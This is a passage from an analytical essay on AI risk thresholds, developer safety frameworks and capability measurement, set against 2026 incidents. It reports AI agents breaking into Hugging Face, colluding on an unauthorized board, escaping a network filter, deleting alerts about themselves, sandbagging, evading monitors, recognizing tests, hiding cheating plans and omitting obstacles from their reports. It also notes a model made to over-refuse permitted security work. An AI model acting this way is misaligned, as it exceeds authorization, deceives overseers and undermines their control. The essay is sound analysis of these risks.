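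Barak also asked what evidence from current AI would change the minds of people who agree with Yudkowsky. One commenter wanted to see models almost never fail at things they are able to do, such as not lying in their reasoning and not deleting a user's code. Another result that would count was a full explanation of how GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model from 2019, works. Either would make that commenter think the world much saner, though probably not that it was safe to go ahead. A second commenter warned that a falling failure rate can look like progress when the underlying problem remains. These answers leave Barak with little evidence he could offer, and he has a point when he calls the before-and-after view anti-empirical. But if the dangerous behaviour is invisible until the end, no amount of good behaviour before then could rule it out.

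### The warning shots of 2026

In the autumn of 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told Barak that he did not expect an AI to scheme against the company that made it, take over its data centre or win its leaders' trust, and then get caught. If that happened repeatedly before any AI could succeed, he would be more hopeful and would agree that people had several opportunities to learn.

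There were serious incidents the following year, though not quite of that kind. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and files on an unauthorized board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. It also reported that about 700 of them joined the attack. At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency.

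These incidents are warning shots, because they did real harm and everyone survived and could investigate them. They fit Barak's prediction that people would see serious failures well before an AI could take over. They also weaken the assumption that copies of a model would reveal one another's secrets, since hundreds of agents worked together on something nobody had asked for. However, about 500 other agents did not join in.

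But the incidents are poor evidence about an AI that is waiting for its chance. METR concluded that the agents in the Hugging Face attack seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the evaluation would be scored. They pursued this noisily, whereas an AI hiding a wish for power would have good reason not to attack a well-known company and draw investigators. Visible failures come disproportionately from systems that are careless or don't mind being seen, so a long record of them can teach people a lot about containment but very little about AIs that wait. Anthropic's intrusions are even harder to interpret, because people had set up the tests wrongly.

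The developer wasn't the first to notice in OpenAI's case, either. According to OpenAI, the attack took place on 11–13 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI didn't establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The failure was observable, as Barak's argument requires, but OpenAI identified its probable source only a week after the attack ended.

How people responded matters at least as much. Another commenter had asked Barak for the least worrying event he expected would cause a pause in AI development. Events in the summer of 2026 partly answer that question. In August OpenAI said it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments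 for several weeks.

The fixes soon failed. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other work in which its most capable models could use tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. According to Reuters, OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

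Companies evidently do respond to warning shots, and faster than anyone responded to the harms of social media. The September escape did much less harm than the July attack, perhaps because containment had improved or perhaps by luck. But OpenAI knew by then that its agents would look for ways out, and one still escaped. Learning about one particular vulnerability helps contain the next model only if that model tries to exploit the same one.

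The companies also chose when to stop and when to start again. Harms had written a year earlier that developers were already seeing a steady trickle of warning signs, none blatant enough to make most of them change course. The July attack was blatant, but the companies stopped for only weeks.

### Alignment research by AI

Lessons can also carry over when systems at one stage do research for the next. In August 2026 Anthropic published work on automated alignment researchers, the waystation that especially interests Carlsmith. If such systems can find methods that work on models more capable than themselves, each generation could help prepare for its successor, as Kraus hopes.

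How much such a success would prove depends on the research problem, since agents do best when a computer can score the answer. The open question in the before-and-after argument is how a system behaves when it has a real chance to take over, and nobody has a way to score that. A method agents find for one set of small models also needs testing on other models and tasks, because it may work only on the ones they used.

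Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI can help researchers see what goes on inside a model, but they add that researchers who can see a problem may still be unable to fix it. They also think that an AI clever enough to solve alignment by itself would be too dangerous to trust with the job. Kraus replies that near-future systems might be capable enough to have useful ideas and still aligned enough to be safe to ask. That hope is reasonable for bounded problems whose results people can check.

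Barak is sceptical of relying on an AI scientist for another reason. He doesn't expect a quiet interval between the day AI becomes an expert researcher and the day powerful agents are in use everywhere, so discoveries may come too late for the systems that need them. People are also slow to apply what they know. In 1996, cryptographers found weaknesses in MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file. Practical attacks followed in 2004, yet many systems were still using MD5 in 2020. He would rather developers always devote a fixed, fairly high share of their computing power to safety than plan to solve the problem in one burst later.

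### Tests that models can recognize

Alignment methods can look better than they are if models can recognize tests. In 2025 Needham and colleagues gave language models transcripts from tests and from ordinary use and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. People scored 0.92. Models have since become more likely to recognize tests.

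Recognising a test affects how models behave. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues, a team from Apollo Research and OpenAI that included Barak, trained models to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. They counted covert actions, such as secretly withholding or distorting relevant information, in tests that differed from the training. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%, which is evidence that a safety method can carry over to new situations. However, the models' reasoning often mentioned that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it, so some of the improvement may have come from the models recognising the tests.

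This is a small, measurable version of Bob's behaviour in front of the townspeople. It shows that a model can behave better when it thinks someone is checking, though the covert actions were minor and don't show that o3 wanted power. A clean test result is therefore less reassuring. Developers can get around part of this problem by watching what models do in ordinary use, as Barak recommends. But ordinary use offers no realistic chance to take over the world, so watching it can't settle the question about the last step either.

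Investigators can also read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack examined the agents' reasoning as well as their behaviour. But training can make this evidence less reliable. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that when they penalized a model for writing down its plans to cheat, it learned to leave the plans out and often went on cheating. MIRI had warned that punishing dangerous thoughts can drive them "underground". Written reasoning may also become harder to follow as models learn less from human text and more from trial and error.

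Monitoring has become harder even without hostile intent from the models. If the trend continues, investigators of a future break-in may learn what the agents did but not why. They would then have trouble telling a clumsy attempt to pass a test from a failed attempt at something worse, and the two require very different fixes.

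## How are stages used to trigger safeguards?

In an if-then commitment, a developer promises that if a model reaches a certain level of ability, a certain protection will be in place. This is meant to work earlier than waiting for a warning shot, which reveals a danger only after it has done harm. Holden Karnofsky, who set out the idea in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, gives the example of a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. The developer of such a model must make sure that users can't easily get it to do so.

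People who disagree about timing can make the same promise. Someone who thinks models will never be able to help build such a weapon can sign it, expecting never to have to act, while someone who expects it next year is promised protection. The developer still has to prepare tests and safeguards before knowing whether it will need them.

### From a capability to a safeguard

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. It involves five decisions, which any if-then commitment has to make in some form:

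1. Name a capability. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.
2. Set a threshold. A "High" model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" one could open up new routes.
3. Choose a test, such as asking the model to break into a computer that the testers have set up for the purpose.
4. Fix the safeguard. A High model needs adequate protection before release. A Critical one also needs it during development, since it could do damage from inside the laboratory.
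5. Decide who judges. OpenAI's own staff assess the model. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review their conclusion, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

The choice of which capabilities to track already leaves a lot out. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The framework does not cover persuasion. A model's ability to copy itself to other computers would be an unusually useful threshold, but the framework lists it only as a subject for research, so no safeguard depends on it.

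A threshold also has to come some way before the danger. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at ability $D$, that ability grows by $g$ points a month, that the developer tests every $m$ months, and that the safeguard takes $d$ months to install. A model might cross the threshold the day after a test, so the threshold $T$ has to satisfy

$$T \le D - g\,(m+d)$$

If ability grows by two points a month, tests come every three months and the safeguard takes four months to put in place, the threshold must be at least 14 points below the danger level. At 1.9 times that pace, METR's central estimate of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, the margin has to be about 27 points. A threshold that was early enough when it was set can therefore become too late if progress speeds up. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests every three months and whenever effective computing power had grown fourfold,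 so that faster growth would bring earlier tests. It aimed for a sixfold margin in computing power, which is enough only if computing power is a good guide to ability.

### Three companies' thresholds

The main frameworks have the same basic form but attach different consequences to a crossing.

| Framework | Thresholds | What a crossing requires |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | High and Critical, in each of three areas | Safeguards before release at High, and during development as well at Critical |
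| Anthropic, 2023 | AI Safety Levels, from ASL-1 upwards | Security and deployment standards for the level, and a pause if they aren't ready |
| Anthropic, version 3.0, 2026 | Less weight on fixed thresholds | Public safety roadmaps and risk reports, with a much weaker promise to pause |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Critical Capability Levels, with an early-warning test below each | A response plan, and a case that the remaining risk is acceptable |

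Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of 2023. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show a low level of autonomy. Each model originally had one level for all its abilities, which suits a pathogen better than a system with very uneven abilities. Anthropic adopted separate capability thresholds in 2024. OpenAI rates each area separately. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the model family as High in cybersecurity and biology but below High in self-improvement.

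Google DeepMind's early-warning tests are the most explicit attempt to build in a safety margin. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the warning level for cyberattacks, and the company began its response plan without concluding that the model had reached the capability level. Its 2025 framework also covers harmful manipulation, the kind of risk that OpenAI had moved out of its own framework. The word "critical" can mislead anyone comparing the two frameworks, because it is OpenAI's top rating but part of the name of every Google DeepMind threshold.

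### February 2026: High in cybersecurity

In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2-Codex, a programming model, was very capable in cybersecurity but below the "High" threshold in its framework. OpenAI expected models to cross that threshold soon, and two months later GPT-5.3-Codex became the first to be rated High for cybersecurity.

Under the 2025 framework, a model is rated High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from operating on a larger scale. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI didn't claim to have proved that GPT-5.3-Codex could do either, but rated it High as a precaution because it couldn't rule this out.

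Some of the evidence was hard to score. The newsletter post *GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6* describes a test in which the model set off an alarm and learned that it had been caught. It then found a leaked password or similar credential in the system's logs, used it to get into the logging system, deleted the alerts about itself and finished the attack. The testers had left the credential there by mistake, so the test didn't properly measure the skill they had in mind. But real attackers rely on mistakes like this, so it seems right to count the result as a sign of danger.

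OpenAI added monitoring, trained the model to refuse harmful requests and restricted some advanced uses to vetted customers. The rating did not stop OpenAI from launching the model.

"Cannot rule out" has since become a common way to cross a threshold. Anthropic had reasoned the same way in May 2025, when it applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 without establishing that the model needed them. The obvious complaint is that a framework that promised to measure danger now records a failure to measure it. But a developer shouldn't wait for proof. Let $p$ be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, $L$ the expected harm that the safeguard would prevent if it has, and $c$ the cost of the safeguard. Applying it is worthwhile when

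$$pL > c, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{c}{L}$$

If the harm would be 50 times the cost of the safeguard, a 2% chance of it is enough to justify the safeguard. This is a good defence of monitoring and vetted access, which are fairly cheap. It helps less when the safeguard is a halt to development, because the cost to the company is enormous and its estimate of the harm, $L$, is open to argument. Decision-makers then have a strong reason to ask for more evidence.

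### September 2026: Critical in cybersecurity

On 7 August OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out the Critical level of cyber capability for its upcoming model Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company called this a preliminary assessment and paused any work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules.

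Less than four weeks later, the company replaced its doubt with a finding. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which makes a model Critical:

- Without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish.

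Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a standard benchmark that asks models to turn known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, all in V8, the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. It also had experts try the model on harder targets. Astra built an attack that let it run commands on a computer when the browser opened a web file. In a well-protected operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

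These feats match the definition much more closely than any benchmark score does, but extrapolating from one browser and one operating system to "many" critical systems takes some judgement. The security firm Irregular tested the successor model in November, and Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that none of the models managed to attack a fully protected target. All 15 of the hardest challenges remained unsolved. A model can therefore probably meet the condition about finding flaws while still falling well short of the one about complete attacks. OpenAI was right not to wait until both conditions were met, since criminals could supply the missing steps themselves.

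When models saturate one test, developers can write another. On a test of flaws disclosed in the same summer months, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. But Critical is OpenAI's top rating, so there was no higher threshold for this increase to cross. thezvi suggests that perhaps there should be a higher level to test for. Although no rating had changed, OpenAI chose to make GPT-6.2 refuse more high-risk requests by default, which made it less useful than its predecessor for permitted security work.

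OpenAI's safeguards for Astra had to cover both criminal use and unauthorized action by the model itself. To limit criminal use, OpenAI relied on refusals, filters and restricted access to the most advanced functions. In tests with prompts designed to get around the rules, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. To guard against unauthorized action, the company encrypted Astra's saved versions, required it to pass alignment tests before wide internal use, and monitored all work in which it used tools.

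Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. This monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of whatever it covers. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern being raised. If the alert is for a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The model could therefore keep running for about an hour after a concern is raised. That is much shorter than the week OpenAI needed to identify its own agents in July, but still long enough for a fast agent to do a good deal.

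Astra's abilities made monitoring necessary, but it was also harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could hide deliberate underperformance and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. OpenAI replies that Astra was less inclined to misbehave. The company imitated the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack and left tempting targets outside the assigned task. Sol went after them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But a week after publishing the card, OpenAI added a caution that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

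The threshold caused a short delay. Besides the training pause that followed the July attack, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. The release began on 3 September, 27 days after the company first said it couldn't rule out the Critical level.

Whether this fulfilled OpenAI's promise depends on when Astra counted as Critical. OpenAI's 2025 framework called for a halt to further development of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards. In August, some training and testing of Astra continued because it already met the new security rules. OpenAI could say that Astra wasn't officially Critical until September, when the safeguards already existed. That is a fair reading of the framework, but it lets a developer postpone the strictest duty by taking longer to decide whether a model is Critical. The duty would be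 harder to postpone if "cannot rule out" counted as crossing the threshold for every purpose.

### Rewriting the rules near the line

In mid-August, OpenAI was also rewriting the framework itself. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* connects the revision with models that were approaching or crossing thresholds, and notes that much of the document dates from 2023. A threshold is a weak safeguard if the company can change it when a model is about to cross it. But OpenAI had to guess what dangerous models would be like when it wrote the framework, and some of those guesses now look wrong. For example, a framework that concentrates on release does little about a model that attacks another company during a test.

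One useful test of a revision is whether it requires more or less at the same level of ability. Most of the changes that OpenAI described in August require more, with alignment and security work earlier in development and tougher safeguards when training expands. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, goes further and argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use, though OpenAI describes that as an aspiration.

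This proposal replaces if-then rules, which let work go ahead until somebody shows that a model has crossed a line, with safety cases, which put the burden of proof on the developer from the start. It also handles uncertainty better, because a poor test result no longer counts in favour of going ahead. Its weakness is that a company can usually find a plausible argument for something it badly wants to do, so much depends on who reviews the argument and whether they can refuse permission.

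The same day, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had acted outside its authorization and fallen short in how it told users about its work, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*. The clearest case of a safety rule preventing a release in 2026 was therefore based on a model's behavior rather than a capability threshold, and applying such a rule requires quite different tests from those that measure what a model can do.

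By November this had become routine. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a model to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. Sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach, matter most during research, when nobody yet knows how far to trust the model. OpenAI says frontier training should happen without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes. The stages are based on a model's access to the world, so every model has to go through them, however capable it is.

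### November 2026: High in self-improvement

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* on 17 November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI had released externally with a High rating for AI self-improvement. The lighter GPT-6.2 Sol, released at the same time, didn't reach that level.

Under the 2025 framework, a model reaches High if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research. A superhuman research scientist would qualify, and so would a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. No GPT-5.6 model had reached High in July, so OpenAI's models took about four months from then to reach it.

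Even an approximate position on this scale can be hard to establish. When METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol before its launch, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the time horizon was about 11 hours if the cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. These results couldn't establish whether Sol had passed a threshold of, for example, 40 hours. METR called none of the figures robust but still judged that Sol was below Critical, since it couldn't fully automate AI research. Such a poor measurement can be enough when a model is far below a threshold, but it is useless near the threshold, where a developer needs it.

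For GPT-6.2, OpenAI used five tests, which thezvi lists:

- Find out why real OpenAI research experiments failed, from their code and logs.
- Write a small program that runs a calculation faster on an OpenAI chip.
- Shorten the time needed to train a small language model to a given level of accuracy.
- Improve an existing language model at a particular task within a fixed budget.
- Train models on data from machine-learning competitions and compare them with reference solutions.

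In thezvi's view, the training-speed test showed a huge jump. All five tests are sensible tasks for a research engineer, but none measures how much more an OpenAI researcher gets done with the model than without it, which is the definition's criterion. thezvi thinks the tests are good enough only when combined with experience of using the model inside the company. OpenAI's figures on how its researchers use agents are closer to the definition, though they don't separate useful work from waste.

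Timing is a problem only for this threshold. The framework requires safeguards for a High model before deployment, but a model that speeds up AI research can do harm as soon as the company's own researchers start using it. In the system card, OpenAI describes two ways this could happen. A model could corrupt research that later decisions depend on, by altering test results, supplying unsuitable training data or giving a misleading account of an experiment. It could also obtain credentials or a copy of a model and run without authorization. The company therefore acted before it expanded internal use. According to Infobae, it evaluated the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research systems and built Control Room, a central system that monitors models and can stop them.

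thezvi praises OpenAI for admitting that the model had crossed the line but doubts that these steps would be enough if it mattered most. The system card contains some support for that. Both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they had met when they reported on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Leaving out an obstacle needn't be deliberate, but it gives researchers a misleading account of an experiment all the same. OpenAI had named that very danger and released the model while it was still investigating the cause.

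OpenAI made this decision about its own product, as every developer does under these frameworks. Outside testers can provide some of the missing independence. For GPT-6.2 they included the UK's AI Security Institute, Irregular and several biology groups. OpenAI found little progress in biology since GPT-6 Astra in its own tests, while Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found a mixture. thezvi suspects that the model noticed some of the tests and held back, which is possible but hard to establish from scores. Readers can see from the disagreement how uncertain the rating is, but the decision was still OpenAI's, since none of these groups could have prevented the release.

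### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic once made the strongest promise of the three companies. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, it committed to stop training more capable models if the safeguards for a level weren't ready, and not to resume until they were.

In early 2026, thezvi agreed in *Claude Opus 4.6* with the decision to release that model under ASL-3, but argued that the testing process behind the levels was breaking down and wasn't on track to give reliable answers for the next major model. For example, Anthropic hadn't managed to draw out the model's full ability in one test of whether it could choose the best moments for harmful actions, so a low score was hard to trust.

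Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate, and that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes roadmaps of its safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

Anthropic mainly argued that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. The company also said that, given the state of evaluation science, it often could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, and that no single company might be able to put some of the higher-level protections in place without help from governments. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told Time he feared that the danger could now build gradually,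 with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

The argument about competition has some merit, because a promise that a company would break under pressure protects nobody and may mislead governments into thinking they needn't act. But the exception for a close race removes the promise when developers are most tempted to take risks. And if three companies are level and each will pause only with a clear lead, none of them will pause, even if all three would prefer to.

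The reports have been useful because they give outsiders more to check. METR, for example, found specific faults in both the February and August reports. Under the old levels, an outsider often had little more than a rating to examine. However, the new policy does not require any particular response when a reviewer finds that a report is wrong.

Anthropic still paused in the summer of 2026 despite its weaker promise, but it did so in response to incidents. OpenAI had kept its thresholds, yet it too paused on a large scale only after an attack on another company. The preliminary finding about Astra was another reason for that pause.

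### Thresholds in law

Legislators have mostly chosen a threshold that is easier to measure than ability. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

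A developer can calculate this number before training begins, and a model cannot change it by underperforming when it detects a test. But it measures the computation used to train the model, and the relationship between that and the model's ability changes every year. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, after three years a developer needs only a twenty-seventh of the computation, or about $3.7 \times 10^{23}$ calculations, to match a model trained exactly at the threshold. The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold will therefore matter more over time.

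California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework of their own and comply with it, but the law leaves them to decide which capabilities should trigger which safeguards. The state can therefore enforce if-then commitments that were once voluntary. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes broadly similar duties.

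The wording of such commitments matters a great deal. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the California law with GPT-5.3-Codex by releasing a High model without the protections against misaligned behaviour that its framework prescribed. OpenAI denied the accusation. Fortune reported that the company called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require those protections only for models that can also act autonomously over long periods. A company that writes its own threshold can leave room for such disputes or change the threshold later. California allows such changes, but the developer must publish the new framework within 30 days and justify any material change.

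## Does the transition come in discrete stages at all?

Legislators and companies have to set their thresholds somewhere, even if nothing in the technology changes at that point. Genewein and colleagues suggest that human-level AI may not transform society in a single step, and that people should prepare for a series of changes across many areas of science and technology. The transition could still have stages on that view, but there would be more of them. Other writers doubt that the important changes happen on particular dates.

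### Uneven abilities

One objection to stages is that AI ability is jagged, meaning that it is far above people's at some tasks and below it at others. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, gives the example of models from 2024 that could solve complex physics problems but couldn't reliably count the r's in "strawberry". AI might automate much of the economy before it can fold clothes. The paper argues that if abilities arrive separately, AGI has no clear finish line.

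The gaps can last for years even if every ability improves steadily. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. METR originally measured time horizons only on software and research tasks, but its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the method to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI can do two-hour programming tasks but only four-minute tasks of some other kind. If both horizons double every seven months, the second takes almost three years to reach two hours. If it doubles half as often, it takes nearly six.

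If a definition of AGI requires every ability, AGI arrives only when the last ability does. That last ability could be folding clothes, long after other abilities had made AI dangerous. Requiring only most abilities avoids this problem, but then the date depends on which ones count.

Hendrycks later led the work on *A Definition of AGI*, which put GPT-5 at 57% of human level. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, written with his input, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expect ordinary research and engineering to close most of the remaining gap. A score can show which abilities lag behind without implying that anything special happens at 100%, so this isn't quite a reversal. Hendrycks and colleagues also keep the word "superintelligence", since a system vastly better than people at virtually everything would have few weak spots left to dispute.

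### "AGI is not a milestone"

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan raise a different objection in *AGI is not a milestone*, an AI Snake Oil essay prompted by OpenAI's release of o3 in 2025. They compare AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a real milestone because nobody could doubt that it had exploded and because it changed the world at once. They expect neither to be true of AGI. Its economic effects will depend on new products, retrained workers and reorganized companies, which they think will take decades.

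They also find a flaw in each way of defining AGI. Some definitions refer to its effects, such as outperforming people at most paid work. But whether an AI can replace a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run experiments on patients, so no laboratory test of the system could determine whether it meets the definition. Other definitions refer to the machine's internal workings, which are hard to observe. The most common kind refers to test results, which developers can improve without making the system more useful.

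If the effects take decades, reaching AGI first also matters much less. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated in 2025 that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones. They expect the country that uses AI better to gain more than the one that invents it.

So far they have been right about announcements, since OpenAI's talk of an "AGI era" in September 2026 changed very little. Such an announcement might once have mattered more, because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft let OpenAI's board declare AGI and end Microsoft's rights to its technology. natlikethat reports in *Why there is no AGI* that the companies replaced that clause in April with a fixed date in 2032.

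Their argument about safety is weaker. They distinguish capability, which belongs to the AI system, from power, which depends on where people let it operate. They conclude that people can keep a very capable system as a tool, and that no level of ability makes losing control inevitable. This works well for an AI that needs a hospital's permission to treat patients, but less well for hacking, because a system that can break into computers can obtain access that nobody gave it. OpenAI's agents did this to Hugging Face in July 2026. People still choose how well to contain such a system, but containment that was good enough for a weaker model may fail for a stronger one.

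### Time horizons and the Epoch index

The two best-known measures of AI's general ability have mostly risen without breaks, whereas one might expect to see some if AI had passed through sharply different stages.

To find a model's time horizon, METR gives it more than a hundred software tasks and has skilled people do the tasks too, to see how long they take. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the next step, which is to fit a curve for the probability of success against the logarithm of the task's length. One way to write the curve is

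$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and $b$ measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that $h$ had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The trend doesn't seem to be an accident of one set of tasks. When METR (2026) recalculated the horizons of 14 models with a new set, most results fell within the earlier confidence intervals.

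The measure is now less precise for the most capable models. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, which left METR with little evidence of where its ability ends. Claude Mythos, which came later, reached about 16 hours.

A success rate of 50% is also a low standard. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, complains that nobody has data for 95% or 99%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* puts that model's horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes for 50% success but only 27 minutes for 80%. Fitting a curve of the form above to both points gives a horizon of about two minutes for 95% and about seven seconds for 99%. These extrapolations are too far from the measurements to be trusted, but they show how much the horizon depends on the chosen success rate.

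METR's tasks are unusually tidy. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, notes that a computer can score all of them, that none involves dealing with other agents, and that few penalize mistakes. He also objects that METR's human completion times come from a small, biased sample. METR has acknowledged that its tasks differ from real ones, but it is still unclear how much the differences matter.

Data from inside the companies suggest that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of real tasks that AI agents can complete. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for unclear or impossible assignments. Estimates derived from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Some of the difference comes from how tasks are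 timed, because an expert who knows the code may need only a tenth of the time that METR's programmers take. Accounting for this still leaves a threefold or fourfold gap.

Naam adds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. This is weaker evidence because researchers choose which tasks to give their agents. As agents improve, people give them harder work, so the success rate may barely change.

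The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more kinds of ability. It rests on estimates of how able each model is and how difficult each benchmark is. In the basic model, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$s_{mb} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's ability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $a_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI can therefore compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models connect the tests. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon.

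When a model scores close to 100% on a test, a large gain in $C_m$ hardly changes its score, so the index needs a steady supply of harder tests. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. The index also reduces an uneven set of abilities to one number and, like the time horizon, relies on tasks that are easy to grade. People have used the index to estimate time horizons for models that METR can't measure well, but this doesn't correct the bias toward easily graded tasks, because both measures share it.

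A smooth index can also accelerate, as Anthropic's version did after October 2025. METR doesn't attribute this to faster growth in training compute, but Naam mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Both could be right, since a company can also spend more on things other than training compute, such as experiments and staff.

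Smooth averages are only limited evidence against stages. Suppose a hundred abilities each appear overnight, at evenly spaced times over ten years. The average rises by one percentage point about every five weeks and looks like a straight line, although every ability arrived suddenly. The curves are a good reason to doubt that AI as a whole will change character on a particular day, but they can't show whether the ability to design a virus will come gradually or all at once.

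### Gradual disempowerment

Some dangers may have no boundary to mark. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose their influence over society without any AI rebelling and without anyone deciding that they should. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers, for example, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers.
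2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in more and more of these roles.
3. Competition favours the companies and governments that make the substitution.
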